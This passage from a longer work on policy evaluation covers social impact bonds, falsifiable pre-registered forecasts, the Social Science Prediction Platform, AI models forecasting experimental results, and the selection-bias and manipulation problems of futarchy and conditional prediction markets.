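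Utah lacked that opposition. United Way, which had arranged the deal, and Salt Lake County paid the investors for the first group of children. None of the parties had much to gain by asking how many flagged children would really have needed special education. Under a 2014 law, passed a year before the first results, the state took over later payments. Meehan (2013) reported at the launch that Utah State University would be the outside evaluator. An independent evaluator can check that the partners applied a formula honestly, but that does not help if the formula is wrong.

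MDRC's *What to Make of Social Impact Bonds* reports that some critics went further and believed bankers had fudged the data to get paid. Honest data would have produced the same payment, so the investors had no need to fudge it. The published formula did at least let outsiders find the flaw within weeks of the first payment.

These contracts are also costly to set up. Olson and Phillips describe separate loan, grant, city and service agreements at Rikers, each of which needed lawyers. Disley and colleagues found that agreeing on an outcome measure at Peterborough took a lot of time and analysis. They also found that the scheme was too small to free up much government money for other uses. A plain grant with a good evaluation would avoid some of this work, but not the cost of measuring the result.

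Payout rates are a poor way to judge social impact bonds, because contracts can set different tests for payment. The Peterborough and Utah bonds both paid out, but only Peterborough's payment depended on a comparison with people outside the programme.

A ministry that wanted investors to fund its job-training pilot could combine the better parts of each contract. It would choose trainees by lottery, as Vera tried to do, and pay for each additional person in work compared with the group not chosen, so investors would earn nothing for trainees who would have found jobs anyway. With 10,000 people in each group and a gain of 5 percentage points, it would pay for 500 people. The ministry could still require a gain of at least 3 points before paying anything, but that would bring back the sudden jump in payment in the Rikers schedule, where a tenth of a percentage point could be worth millions.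 A payment that rose gradually from zero above the threshold would give both sides less reason to dispute small differences in the result.

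## Forecasts collected before the results

Investors in a social impact bond have to estimate how well a service will work before they pay for it, but they have no reason to publish the estimate. Some researchers now collect such estimates openly by asking other people to predict a study's result, storing the answers, and comparing them with the result. A ministry could do the same for a new programme, provided the result could prove the prediction wrong.

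### What makes a forecast falsifiable

"Training will help people into work" is almost impossible to refute, because a supporter can always point to another year, another group or another definition of work. For the job-training pilot, a forecast that could fail would need six parts:

- **Outcome:** being in paid work, according to payroll tax records.
- **Population:** unemployed people who entered the lottery for places.
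- **Date:** 12 months after the lottery.
- **Comparison:** the applicants who did not win a place.
- **Size:** employment 4 percentage points higher among the winners.
- **Range:** an 80% chance that the measured gain will be between 1 and 7 points.

A useful forecast specifies a date, a comparison, and a range. The date prevents the sponsor from waiting indefinitely for better results. Without a comparison, an economic recovery can make the forecast come true even if the policy had no effect. The range shows how much a result should surprise the forecaster, since a gain of 2 points falls within a forecast of "1 to 7" but outside one of "3 to 5".

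Scholars often omit these details too. In *Registering Theory-Based Predictions in Political Science*, Miller (2024) found that 817 of 5,559 articles in leading international relations journals contained a prediction. Only 27 predicted a specific event within a stated period, and Miller judged that 12 contained a prediction that could be proved wrong. Half of the events in those 27 articles were due eight or more years after publication, and one was due after 78 years.

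Miller proposes that scholars register predictions publicly before the outcome is known. His template has fields for the theory behind the prediction, the cases it covers, how the researcher will measure each variable, the predictions themselves, and the conditions for updating them. It also includes the scoring method and a baseline to beat, such as a 50–50 guess or the predictions of an AI language model. The researcher should predict every known case the theory covers, to avoid choosing only the easy ones. The equivalent for a government would be to forecast the results of every programme it launches in a year, including those its officials doubt.

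Officials may also act on a prediction and so change the outcome. Miller would leave a case unscored if the conditions behind the prediction changed. This is fair, because a forecast for a 20-week course is a poor guide to the results of one that a budget cut shortened to five weeks. But a sponsor could excuse almost any bad forecast by arguing that the programme was not delivered as intended. The plan should therefore list the changes that would leave the forecast unscored. Poor attendance should not be on that list, because a good forecaster would allow for it.

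### Why predicting counts for more than explaining

Many philosophers of science hold that a theory gains more support from predicting a result than from being fitted to a known one. Choi's *Preregistration and Predictivism* sets out several versions of this view. The strictest comes from Ronald Giere, who argued that facts built into a hypothesis provide no evidence for it because they could not have refuted it.

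A milder version, from Patrick Maher, uses 100 coin flips. Peter correctly predicts the first 99 without seeing them. Adel watches the same 99 flips and reports them accurately. Both then predict that the last flip will be heads. Most people would trust Peter, because his record suggests that he has a reliable method, whereas Adel's report is no evidence that he can predict flips.

Many philosophers, though, ask whether the data were used to construct a theory, rather than which came first. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit before Einstein developed general relativity, yet scientists thought it strongly supported his theory because he had not used it to construct the theory. Outsiders can rarely tell what officials had in mind when they explained a result, so a forecast dated before the results is the practical way to show that the results did not shape the explanation.

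Maher's argument also suggests that a ministry should publish all its forecasts. Choi points out that a method looks more reliable than it is if we see only its successes. If Peter had made thousands of predictions and shown us only the best 99, we would have no reason to trust him about the last flip.

### The Social Science Prediction Platform

Researchers rarely record what their colleagues expected a study to find, which makes it hard to judge afterwards how new the finding is. In *Predicting research results can mean better science and better advice* (2019), the economist Eva Vivalt gave this as a reason to collect forecasts in one place. She and Stefano DellaVigna lead the Social Science Prediction Platform, a free website for collecting them.

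A research team posts a survey, usually 5 to 20 minutes long, that describes its study and asks forecasters to predict the effect. The team can invite its own experts or open the survey to everyone. Most forecasters are academics and graduate students, though some are policymakers. A paid panel ensures that each survey gets a reasonable number of answers. By mid-2026 the Social Science Prediction Platform had collected 76,313 predictions on 150 studies.

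Forecasters can answer until the survey closes, before they have seen the results. One survey, on a year-long pilot of flexible personal leave at the travel company Trip.com, stays open until the pilot's last day in April 2027. Once the *Journal of Development Economics* has reviewed a study's plan and promised publication, it encourages the authors to post the study on the platform for forecasts before outcome data are available.

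Researchers have used the forecasts in three main ways. The simplest is to find out whether a result is surprising. Dean Yang, an economist who studies health decisions in Mozambique, says on the website of the Social Science Prediction Platform that experts expected one public health programme to raise HIV testing substantially, but it lowered testing. A surprise this large might mean that the experts misunderstood the problem or that something went wrong with the study, so both are worth checking.

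Forecasts can also make a null result more informative. In *How can you use the Social Science Prediction Platform for development papers?*, David McKenzie, an economist at the World Bank, and Edward Miguel describe a study of housing subsidies for refugees in Jordan. The subsidies had no effect on some of the main outcomes and a negative effect on others, and the results were typically worse than experts had predicted. Readers who see the forecasts learn that a widely shared expectation was wrong, whereas "no significant effect" on its own sounds as if the study found nothing.

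The third use of forecasts is to answer people who say afterwards that they knew the result all along. McKenzie has often heard "we never thought that would work" after a small or zero effect. Researchers running the Chennai sleep experiment asked economists and sleep scientists for predictions, and the findings were entirely contrary to them. The journal's editor and referees encouraged the researchers to feature the contrast prominently. In government, a ministry would benefit most from this defence if it collected forecasts from the people most likely to make the claim later, such as the finance ministry and the opposition's spokesperson on employment.

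Forecasts can also help before a programme starts. If nearly everyone expects an effect too small for the pilot to detect, McKenzie and Miguel suggest redesigning the programme or enlarging the sample. They also recommend asking what will happen to the comparison group. McKenzie's team tested ways to reduce irregular migration from The Gambia, but migration had fallen sharply on its own by the time the programme began. Local experts still greatly overestimated it. The team had not thought to ask for a forecast of migration without the programme. Such a forecast is the fifth item on Halberstadt's list.

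### How accurate are the experts?

The first 100 projects on the platform, posted between 2020 and 2024, drew 53,298 forecasts. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) compared the forecasts with results from the 66 projects where results were available. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast still predicted the actual effect well. If studies with disappointing results take longer to report, leaving out the other 34 projects would understate the overestimate.

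Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field of the study did not help. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. Some people forecast well across many studies, so past accuracy is a better way for a minister to choose between two economists advising on job training than how sure they sound or whether they specialize in the subject.

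The optimism is hard to reduce. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, researchers told some forecasters that pilot evidence suggested the trial might find no significant effect. These forecasters remained too optimistic, and those who called themselves experts in the area were the most resistant to this information. The survey's format can also raise forecasts. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) found in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* that people gave higher forecasts when they used a slider with a wider range. A ministry could avoid this by asking people to type a number.

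Individual experts are only somewhat better than chance even at ranking programmes. Otis collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academics about seven large experiments for *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds*. Asked in effect which of two policies would work better, 65% of individuals chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Averaging forecasts makes them much more accurate. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academics to predict how 15 treatments, such as different incentives, would change people's effort on a task. The average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, and it was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasters.

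The reason is that some errors cancel and others do not. Suppose that every expert shares a bias *b*, and that each also makes independent errors of their own with a standard deviation of *σ*. The typical error (the root mean squared error) of the average of *n* forecasts is then

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}.$$

If experts all overestimate the effect of job training by 2 points, and their individual errors around that shared bias have a standard deviation of 4 points, a single expert's typical error is about 4.5 points. Averaging the forecasts of 25 experts reduces it to about 2.2 points. The average of a thousand forecasts would still be off by about 2 points, because averaging cannot remove optimism that all the experts share.

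DellaVigna and Vivalt therefore recommend giving more weight to forecasters with good records and shrinking the average forecast. For example, if past forecasts for training schemes were twice as large as the measured effects, the ministry could halve the next one. According to the Social Science Prediction Platform's *Newsletters*, forecasts adjusted this way can improve the calculation of how large a study needs to be, even when they come from a small crowd.

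### AI forecasts from study plans

An AI model can produce forecasts in minutes, while a panel takes time to assemble. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used models to simulate people's responses and predicted the effects of experiments from them. Most were survey experiments in psychology and political science, which only require a model to predict how someone will answer a question. It is harder to predict whether a programme will change what people do months later.

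In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked AI models to predict treatment effects directly. The models read the registrations and pre-analysis plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, without internet access. For each question, they gave an expected effect and a range. The topics included school phone bans, AI tutoring and encouragement for job seekers.

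A model could cheat without meaning to if the results were in its training data, so Vivalt screened for leaks in several ways:

1. She used only papers whose results first appeared in 2026, and tested each model only on results released after the date its training knowledge ended.
2. She searched for earlier disclosures in places such as seminar abstracts, slides and press coverage, and excluded the whole paper if any of its results had come out early.
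3. She asked the models to report any result they remembered. They reported none for the papers she kept, but did recognise some from papers she had already excluded.

She also removed up to half of the papers, starting with those each model had predicted best, in case the good predictions came from leaks. The models still did better than a simple average on the rest. Leaks could still explain the results, but only if they were widespread.

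The plans produced 14,103 possible questions, most of which Vivalt could not match to a single number in the finished paper. After further checks, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could be tested only on the 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD for predicting each paper's effects from the average of the other papers.

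The errors look small partly because the effects are small. In the job-training pilot, where about 40% of people would find work anyway, one standard deviation is 49 percentage points. An error of 0.053 SD is about 2.6 points, and 0.082 SD is about 4 points. The ministry's success threshold is 3 points, so if a model made its usual error on this pilot, a forecast of +4 points would leave considerable doubt about whether the scheme would pass.

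The simple average is also an easy benchmark to beat, because it uses the effect of a phone ban to predict the effect of a savings scheme. Vivalt tried a harder benchmark on older studies of development programmes. She predicted each study's result from other studies of the same type, with a median error of 0.093 SD. Those studies had larger effects, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. She did not ask human experts the same questions, so her test does not show whether a model would beat a good panel.

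Some of the remaining error comes from chance differences between a study's result and the true effect, so even someone who knew the true effect would not predict the result exactly. Where the papers gave enough information to calculate this share, it was nearly two-fifths of GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error.

Five of the six models estimated their uncertainty well. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and the rates for these five were between 74.7% and 82.9%. The ranges from the oldest model, GPT-5.1, were too narrow and contained the result only 65.3% of the time. The models' errors tended to be larger where their ranges were wider.

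A ministry could use these ranges to decide which ideas to pilot. If the whole range for a scheme is below the success threshold, a pilot is unlikely to be worth the money. If the range runs from well below the threshold to well above it, a pilot could change the decision. According to Vivalt, ranking ideas by the top of their range instead of the middle would replace 21% to 40% of the ideas in the top tenth. Part of that difference comes from noise in small studies, so the ministry would need to compare pilots of similar size.

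Her sample favours the models somewhat, because it includes only studies with detailed plans and results that fit the questions, and these may be the easiest to forecast. Plans with longer descriptions tended to get better forecasts, another reason for officials to describe a programme in full before it starts.

Forecasts that are easy to produce also create a new way to cheat. A sponsor could ask several models, or describe the scheme in several ways, and publish the most convenient answer. Asking the same model the same question again would not help the sponsor much, because repeated forecasts were almost identical, but changing the description probably would. The evaluators should therefore choose the model and the wording, and file both with the plan.

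### Scoring a forecast and its range

Suppose the pilot has 10,000 people in each group and finds a gain of 1 point. Before the results came in, the programme's sponsor filed a confident forecast, a panel of outside reviewers filed a less confident one, and a nervous official gave a range that covered almost any result.

The basic score is the distance between the forecast and the result. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Top Forecasters* page divides this distance by the outcome's standard deviation (SD) at baseline, to compare forecasts about wages with forecasts about test scores. The sponsor's error of 4 points becomes 0.08 SD, and the panel's error of 1 point becomes 0.02 SD.

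Scoring the range is harder, because a forecaster could always be right by making it enormous. Statisticians often use the interval score, which adds a penalty for missing to the width of the range. For an 80% range it is

$$\text{score} = \text{width} + 10 \times \text{distance by which the result falls outside the range},$$

and a lower score is better.

| Forecaster | Forecast | 80% range | Error | Width | Penalty | Interval score |
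|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | +5 | +3 to +7 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Panel | +2 | −1 to +5 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Nervous official | +2 | −10 to +14 | 1 | 24 | 0 | 24 |

The sponsor's range was 2 points too high and received a penalty of 20. The official's range contained the result but was so wide that it was no more useful than the sponsor's, and the two ranges received the same score.

The multiplier of 10 rewards forecasters for giving an honest 80% range. Lowering the bottom of the range by 1 point always adds 1 to the score, but it reduces the penalty by 10 if the result falls below the range. This is worth doing only if the forecaster thinks the chance of such a result is more than 10%. The same reasoning applies at the top, so the best strategy is to leave a 10% chance on each side.

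The panel did well here, but a forecast of no effect would also have missed by only 1 point. Scoring against Miller's baseline guards against giving credit for this kind of accuracy. A single result is also weak evidence of skill, because even a well-calibrated 80% range will miss one time in five. The ministry would need scores from dozens of programmes to tell which forecasters to trust.

Forecasters also need to know the size of the pilot. Chance affects the result of a small pilot more, so the forecast range has to be wider.

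### A forecast and a success threshold are different things

A forecast should use evidence to predict what will happen, while a success threshold is a judgement, based on costs and benefits, about what result would be good enough. If a training course costs £600 per person and the ministry values getting one more person into work at £20,000, training 100 people costs £60,000 and must get three more of them into work to break even. The threshold is therefore 3 percentage points, whether experts expect a gain of 1 point or 10.

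A programme can therefore miss its forecast and still succeed. If the sponsor predicted a gain of 6 points and a large pilot found a clear gain of 5, the forecast was too high but the training was worth the money. A programme can also beat its forecast and fail, as when the sponsor predicted half a point and the pilot found 1 point. Officials who confuse the forecast with the success threshold can say the second programme "exceeded expectations", which is true but irrelevant to whether it should continue.

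A sponsor has reason to want a low threshold because it is easier to pass, and a low forecast because people judge results against what they were told to expect. If officials earn credit for how far a programme beats its forecast, their best strategy is to predict the smallest effect that others will accept. Rewarding accuracy instead makes honest forecasts their best strategy.

Sponsors asking for money, though, have an incentive to forecast high, because a finance ministry is less likely to fund a scheme with a low forecast. This may be part of the reason for predictions like the 24-point gain expected from vocational training in Turkey. An official might promise 10 points in the bid and then, once the money arrives, file a forecast of 2 points with the evaluation plan.

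The simplest remedy is to use the same forecast in the bid and the evaluation plan, next to a threshold that the finance ministry has worked out from the costs. A sponsor who exaggerates would then get a poor accuracy score, and one who lowballs would risk losing the money. These pressures won't balance exactly, because an official may care far more about this year's budget than about a score in three years' time, when someone else may have the job. Publishing an outside forecast beside the sponsor's, from a panel, an AI model or a market price, would help. A large gap between the two would give the finance ministry a reason to ask questions before it paid.

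A sponsor should also be free to forecast a result below the threshold. A sponsor who forecasts a gain of 2 points, with a range from −1 to +5, is admitting that the scheme will probably fail a 3-point test. A pilot may still be sensible, because the ministry can drop the scheme if it fails and expand it if the gain is 5. If the finance ministry rejected every such bid, sponsors would soon inflate their forecasts to clear the threshold.

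## Prediction markets on policy

The finance ministry could also take its outside forecast from a prediction market. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out according to what later happens, so they lose money if their forecasts are wrong. Some economists want to go further and use the prices to choose between policies.

### From a price to a probability

A simple contract pays £1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose a contract on the job-training pilot clearing its 3-point threshold costs 30p. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% expects to get back 50p on average, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 10% sells, which pushes the price down. If the price settles at 30p, people read it as a 30% chance.

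The market price is a rough estimate of an event's probability, because a rich trader can move it more than a well-informed trader with little money. Traders also tend to overpay for contracts on unlikely events when trading is expensive. When there are few traders, organisers often use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell and adjusts its price after each trade. The organiser covers the program's losses, in effect paying for the information.

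In a conditional market, traders bet on the outcome if the government adopts a policy, and get their money back if it does not. A second market covers the opposite case. *Conditional Markets*, a 2002 set of slides by the economist Robin Hanson, uses the example of troop movements and war. With invented prices, suppose a contract that pays $1 if the troops move costs 30 cents, and one that pays $1 if they move and war follows costs 6 cents. The implied chance of war if the troops move is 6/30, or 20%. If the same calculation gives 10% when the troops stay, moving them seems to double the risk.

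### Voting on values, betting on beliefs

Hanson proposed a form of government, futarchy, based on this comparison. *Futarchy* suggests that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, which might start from GDP and add health, leisure, inequality and the environment. Speculators would then bet on what that measure would be with and without each proposed policy. If the prices clearly implied higher welfare with the policy, it would become law.

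Hanson argues that governments often adopt policies that informed people already know to be harmful. In his view, putting them in charge would not help, because they might serve themselves. In a market, people who know little either stay out or lose money until they stop. He cites orange juice futures that improved on government weather forecasts, and betting markets that beat Hewlett-Packard's own forecasts of its printer sales.

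Futarchy fixes its success criteria in advance, as the Troubled Families programme did, and also has traders estimate what would happen without the policy. Unlike orange juice traders, who cannot cause a frost, traders in a futarchy can influence the outcome they are predicting, because their prices decide which policy goes ahead.

### A false effect of 12 points

Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad. An employment index will be 70 in a good year and 50 in a bad one, and the proposed policy has no effect on it. The government can see how the economy is doing before traders can, and it adopts the policy 80% of the time in good years and 20% of the time in bad ones.

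| Economy | Index | Chance of this economy with the policy | Chance of this economy without the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 70 | 40% | 10% |
| Bad | 50 | 10% | 40% |

The government adopts the policy half the time, and four in five of those years are good. The fair price of a contract that pays £1 per index point and counts only if the government adopts the policy is therefore

$$0.8 \times 70 + 0.2 \times 50 = 66.$$

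Without the policy the proportions reverse, and the fair price is 54. A useless policy therefore appears to add 12 points to the index. Traders who know the policy is useless still cannot correct this, because anyone who sold the first contract at 60 would lose 6 points on average whenever the bet stood.

The error can also make a good policy look harmful. Suppose a stimulus adds 5 points, and the government adopts it in 80% of bad years and 20% of good ones. The prices will be 59 with the stimulus and 66 without it, so traders will appear to expect it to do harm.

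In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight compares conditional prediction markets to research on vitamin D. People with high levels of the vitamin are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer and thinner, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself does little. In a 2004 survey of prediction markets, the economists Wolfers and Zitzewitz had already warned that conditional markets do not solve the usual problem of separating correlation from causation.

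### Hanson's replies

Hanson has discussed this problem, which he calls decision selection bias, since 1999. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he argues that it arises only when traders set a price, new information then appears, and the decision depends on that information. His remedies are meant to interrupt this sequence.

One remedy is for officials to reveal what they know, or trade on it themselves, shortly before an announced decision date. In the example, once traders know which kind of year it is, both contracts are worth 70 in a good year and 50 in a bad one, so the false effect vanishes. But officials would have to reveal everything that might sway them, including private motives. Dynomight points out that if the chair of Tesla's board secretly hated Elon Musk, her firing him could be a sign of other damage to come, and the share price conditional on his dismissal would be low even if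 a new chief executive would do better.

In *Mantic Monday* in January 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested a variation in which traders bet today on what the conditional prices will be on the eve of the decision, when everyone knows more about the economy. In the example, the expected price on that eve is 60 in both markets, which is correct. The method fails if the decision depends on something still hidden on the eve.

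Another remedy Hanson suggests is to let the prices make the decision, so that no official's private information matters. Dynomight gives a counterexample with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organisers flip the coin whose contract has the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund bets on the other coin. If someone may discover the truth about coin B before the market closes, its contract is nearly risk-free because the buyer either wins $1 or gets a refund. Traders should therefore pay more for B, although A is the better coin.

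Bolton Bailey ran Dynomight's coin example as a real market and revealed coin B's true bias a day before the close. Before the reveal, traders bid B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted, but the prices were right by the end. Hanson accepts that the early prices were misleading and would hold a new market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options.

That leaves information that traders hold but have not yet shared. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, an essay on LessWrong, imagines a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars. If traders believe that only a prosperous country would approve it, approval becomes a sign of prosperity, and a contract conditional on approval is worth more. The belief then sustains itself. The essay shows that this could happen, but its only field evidence is weak. Ford once ran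 internal markets on whether customers would like new car features, and traders overestimated the less popular ones. They may have assumed that any feature Ford tested must have some merit. But Ford later said that it had never shown some of these features to customers, and it may have cancelled those bets.

#### Leaving some decisions to chance

Hanson's most promising remedy is to randomise. In *Decision Selection Bias* he suggests that a futarchy randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted. Whether this helps depends on which contracts pay out:

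| Rule | Price with policy | Price without | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomising | 66 | 54 | 12 |
| A coin flip decides 5% of cases, and all contracts count | 65.7 | 54.3 | 11.4 |
| A coin flip decides 5% of cases, and only those contracts count | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Chance rejects 5% of approved policies, and all contracts count | 66 | 54.6 | 11.4 |
| Chance rejects 5% of approved policies, and the "without" contract counts only for those | 66 | 66 | 0 |

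If every contract counts, randomising 5% of decisions removes only 5% of the error. To get the false effect below one point, the government would have to make about 92% of decisions at random. The method in the bottom row disrupts policy least, because it never forces the government to adopt a policy it would have turned down. It gives the right answer because both prices now apply to years in which the government wanted the policy. A reader commenting on Hanson's post asked whether the contracts would need to depend on the random decision. Judging by the table, at least one of them does.

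If only a small share of contracts counted, traders would get a refund on most of their bets, which would leave them little reason to do research. *Replication Markets* (2020), on a project that used markets to judge scientific papers, describes the standard solution. If a contract has a 5% chance of counting, the organisers multiply its payoff by 20, so the expected reward is the same as in an ordinary market.

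Randomising also makes manipulation cheaper. The LessWrong essay describes a hypothetical bad contractor, Pork, Inc., that bids up its own price in a market where 1% of contracts count and officials follow the price 80% of the time. Pork could risk nearly 160 times the value of the government contract and still expect a profit, because it would seldom have to pay for its bets. Larger payoffs would give honest traders a reason to bet against Pork, but both sides would need enough money to cover enormous losses when a contract did count.

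Theorists have found that some randomness in choosing between options is hard to avoid. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), a rule that always picks the option with the best price does not reliably reward honest forecasts, but a randomised rule can. With a randomised rule, however, the decision maker must sometimes choose an option that is forecast to be worse, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out.

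A ministry willing to randomise might as well run a pilot and let people bet on its result. Because a lottery would decide who takes part, a contract on the difference in employment between lottery winners and losers would not have this kind of selection problem. The contract's price would be one more forecast to compare with those of the experts and AI models.

### Markets on scientific findings

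The nearest evidence for such a market comes from bets on whether scientific findings will replicate, meaning that a new team repeating the experiment gets a significant effect in the same direction. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects covering 103 findings in psychology, economics and social science, in which researchers traded with money from the organisers. If a final price of at least 50% counts as a prediction of success, the markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly. Always guessing "no" would have been right about half the time, since 49% of the findings replicated.

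Simple surveys of the same traders were right 66% of the time, so the markets improved accuracy fairly little. A 2026 analysis, *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, collected forecasts for 3,000 papers and checked them against 37 replications. Markets were again right 73% of the time, and structured group discussions were right 68% of the time.

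In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024), Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues used market prices to choose which studies to replicate. They gave 162 social scientists $50 each to trade on 41 online experiments, and announced that they would replicate the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two picked at random from the remaining 17. The random picks gave traders a reason to trade on the middle group, where payoffs were 8.5 times larger to make up for the low chance of selection. Ten of the top 12 studies replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12.

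Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found a weaker link for classic psychology studies. In all three sets of markets, traders were too optimistic on average:

| Markets | Findings tested | Average price | Share replicated | Correlation of price and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | 103 | 63% | 49% | 0.58 |
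| Holzmeister and colleagues | 26 | 58.5% | 54% | 0.51 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 28 | 70% | 57% | 0.43 |

These results probably overstate how accurate a market on a policy would be. Traders could read the original study and the replication plan, and they only had to answer yes or no. Choosing a study for replication also does not change whether its finding is true, so these markets avoided the problem of a useless policy appearing to work because the economy is good.

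### The Policy Analysis Market

The American government once paid for conditional markets on its own policies, but cancelled the project before the public could trade. Hanson, a member of the team, describes the project in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. In 2001 DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, asked for proposals to test prediction markets on problems relevant to its work. One of the two winning firms, Net Exchange, planned markets on eight countries in the Middle East. Traders would forecast each country's military activity, political instability and economic growth every quarter, as well as American activity there. They could also bet on combinations, such as how withdrawing American troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there and in neighbouring countries.

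In a trial, a dozen students traded for real money over several days but made only about a dozen trades, which Hanson calls a serious failure. The team then tested an automated market maker, with which six traders in a laboratory set 255 prices in five minutes. The budget for subsidising trades was $50,000, so the team limited individual bets to a few tens of dollars. The team planned to start on 1 September 2003 with 100 testers, each given $100, and to open the market to the public in January 2004.

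On 28 July 2003 Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the project at a press conference. Newspapers the next day described it as "unbelievably stupid" and "grotesque" (Meirowitz and Tucker, 2004, *Learning from Terrorism Markets*), and the Defense Department cancelled it the same day. In *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003), Wyden's office objected that bidders would profit from assassinations, coups and missile attacks, and that $8 million was too much for a "morally questionable, dubiously useful" programme.

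Hanson says the senators were wrong to claim that people could bet on individual terrorist attacks. But a sample screen on the project's website did include the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack as colourful examples. With bets of a few tens of dollars, nobody could have made much from either. According to Hanson, nobody in Congress asked whether the team could drop the offending examples, and DARPA did not defend the project. The project was also in the same office as Total Information Awareness, a surveillance programme whose privacy problems had already led the Senate to cut the office's funding. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence about whether the markets would have worked.

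### Grants chosen by market

Most recent attempts at futarchy come from cryptocurrency projects. Many of these projects are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote on proposals. *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback* (Weiss, 2026) compares them to public companies. Some investors now think voting by members has failed, which has revived interest in futarchy.

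Optimism, which runs a group of linked blockchains, tested the idea in 2025 by comparing a market with its own expert committee. It specified beforehand that each would choose five projects to receive 100,000 of Optimism's tokens, and that success would be measured by the increase over 84 days in total value locked, meaning the value of the assets users had deposited. Optimism noted that forecasters had nothing real to lose because they traded with play money.

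Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* found that the market's choices grew more than the committee's, but the difference came from one outlier, Balancer & Beets, which the committee had ranked just below its cutoff. One project is too little to show that markets choose better. The forecasts were also poor. A participant in the forum discussion of *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* calculated that traders had expected deposits to grow by about $239 million, while they actually grew by about $31 million. The participant suggested that some of that growth could have come from rising token prices or a fall in the dollar, since Optimism measured deposits in dollars.

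A more basic flaw in the contest was that forecasters estimated how much each project would grow if it received a grant, not how much difference the grant would make. A project that was going to grow anyway therefore looked like a good choice, much as families whose problems were already easing looked like successes for Troubled Families. Optimism did treat the effect of the grants as a separate question in its later analysis.

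The Uniswap Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency exchange, used a similar market to award two grants of $450,000 each (*Conditional Funding Markets*). In the foundation's review, Geer (2025) called the pilot successful but reported that insiders had more influence than expected and that many people found forecasting total value locked too complicated.

By October 2026, decision markets controlled $50.5 million in funds across 22 DAOs, according to *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, a report by the cryptocurrency investment firm Galaxy. Commercial prediction markets are far larger, with billions of dollars in monthly trades, but in January 2026 sports made up 81% of the volume at Kalshi, the main American exchange, and 37% at its rival Polymarket.

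American law can allow contracts on ordinary policy. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission may ban contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gambling or illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. That power would cover the examples that led to the cancellation of the Policy Analysis Market. In 2024 a federal court let Kalshi offer contracts on which party would control Congress, and the regulator dropped its appeal in 2025. A contract on employment after a training bill involves none of the listed subjects, though it would still have to meet the general rules for exchanges.

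### Thin markets and insiders

Few people would trade on a job-training pilot for fun, so the ministry would have to pay them. This need not cost much. Holzmeister and colleagues gave their traders about $8,100 in all, and an average of 48 people traded on each finding in the first round of Chandrashekar and colleagues' markets. But in a small market, a programme's sponsor could move the price in its favour with a modest sum, and officials might act on that price before anyone corrected it.

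Insiders are harder to deal with. In January 2026 somebody bet $32,000 that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, would be captured, just before a secret American operation captured him. Alexander argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but makes prices more accurate. That is fair when the insider only has information, but an official who can delay a course or cancel a policy can also make a bet come true. The chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase did this, apparently as a joke, when he ended a call with investors by listing words that people had bet he would say.

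This makes Hanson's remedies conflict with each other. He wants decision makers to trade in order to remove the selection problem, but trading gives them a financial stake in the decision. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof that, in some decision markets, even a neutral trader with full information can profit by causing the worse option to win. Publishing what officials know and banning them from trading seems safer. Proposers also need monitoring. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes ways for them to raise the price of their own proposals without creating any value, and concludes that such systems still need human reviewers.

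### Disputes over what happened

Someone must also decide the outcome of each bet. In 2025 Polymarket traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. Some news organisations called the jacket he wore a suit and others did not. After several reversals, the people voting on the outcome decided that it was not one. Another contract named as its source a map that showed Russia capturing the town of Myrnohrad. The institute behind the map later said the change had not been approved, and it dismissed a member of staff, but Polymarket had already paid out.

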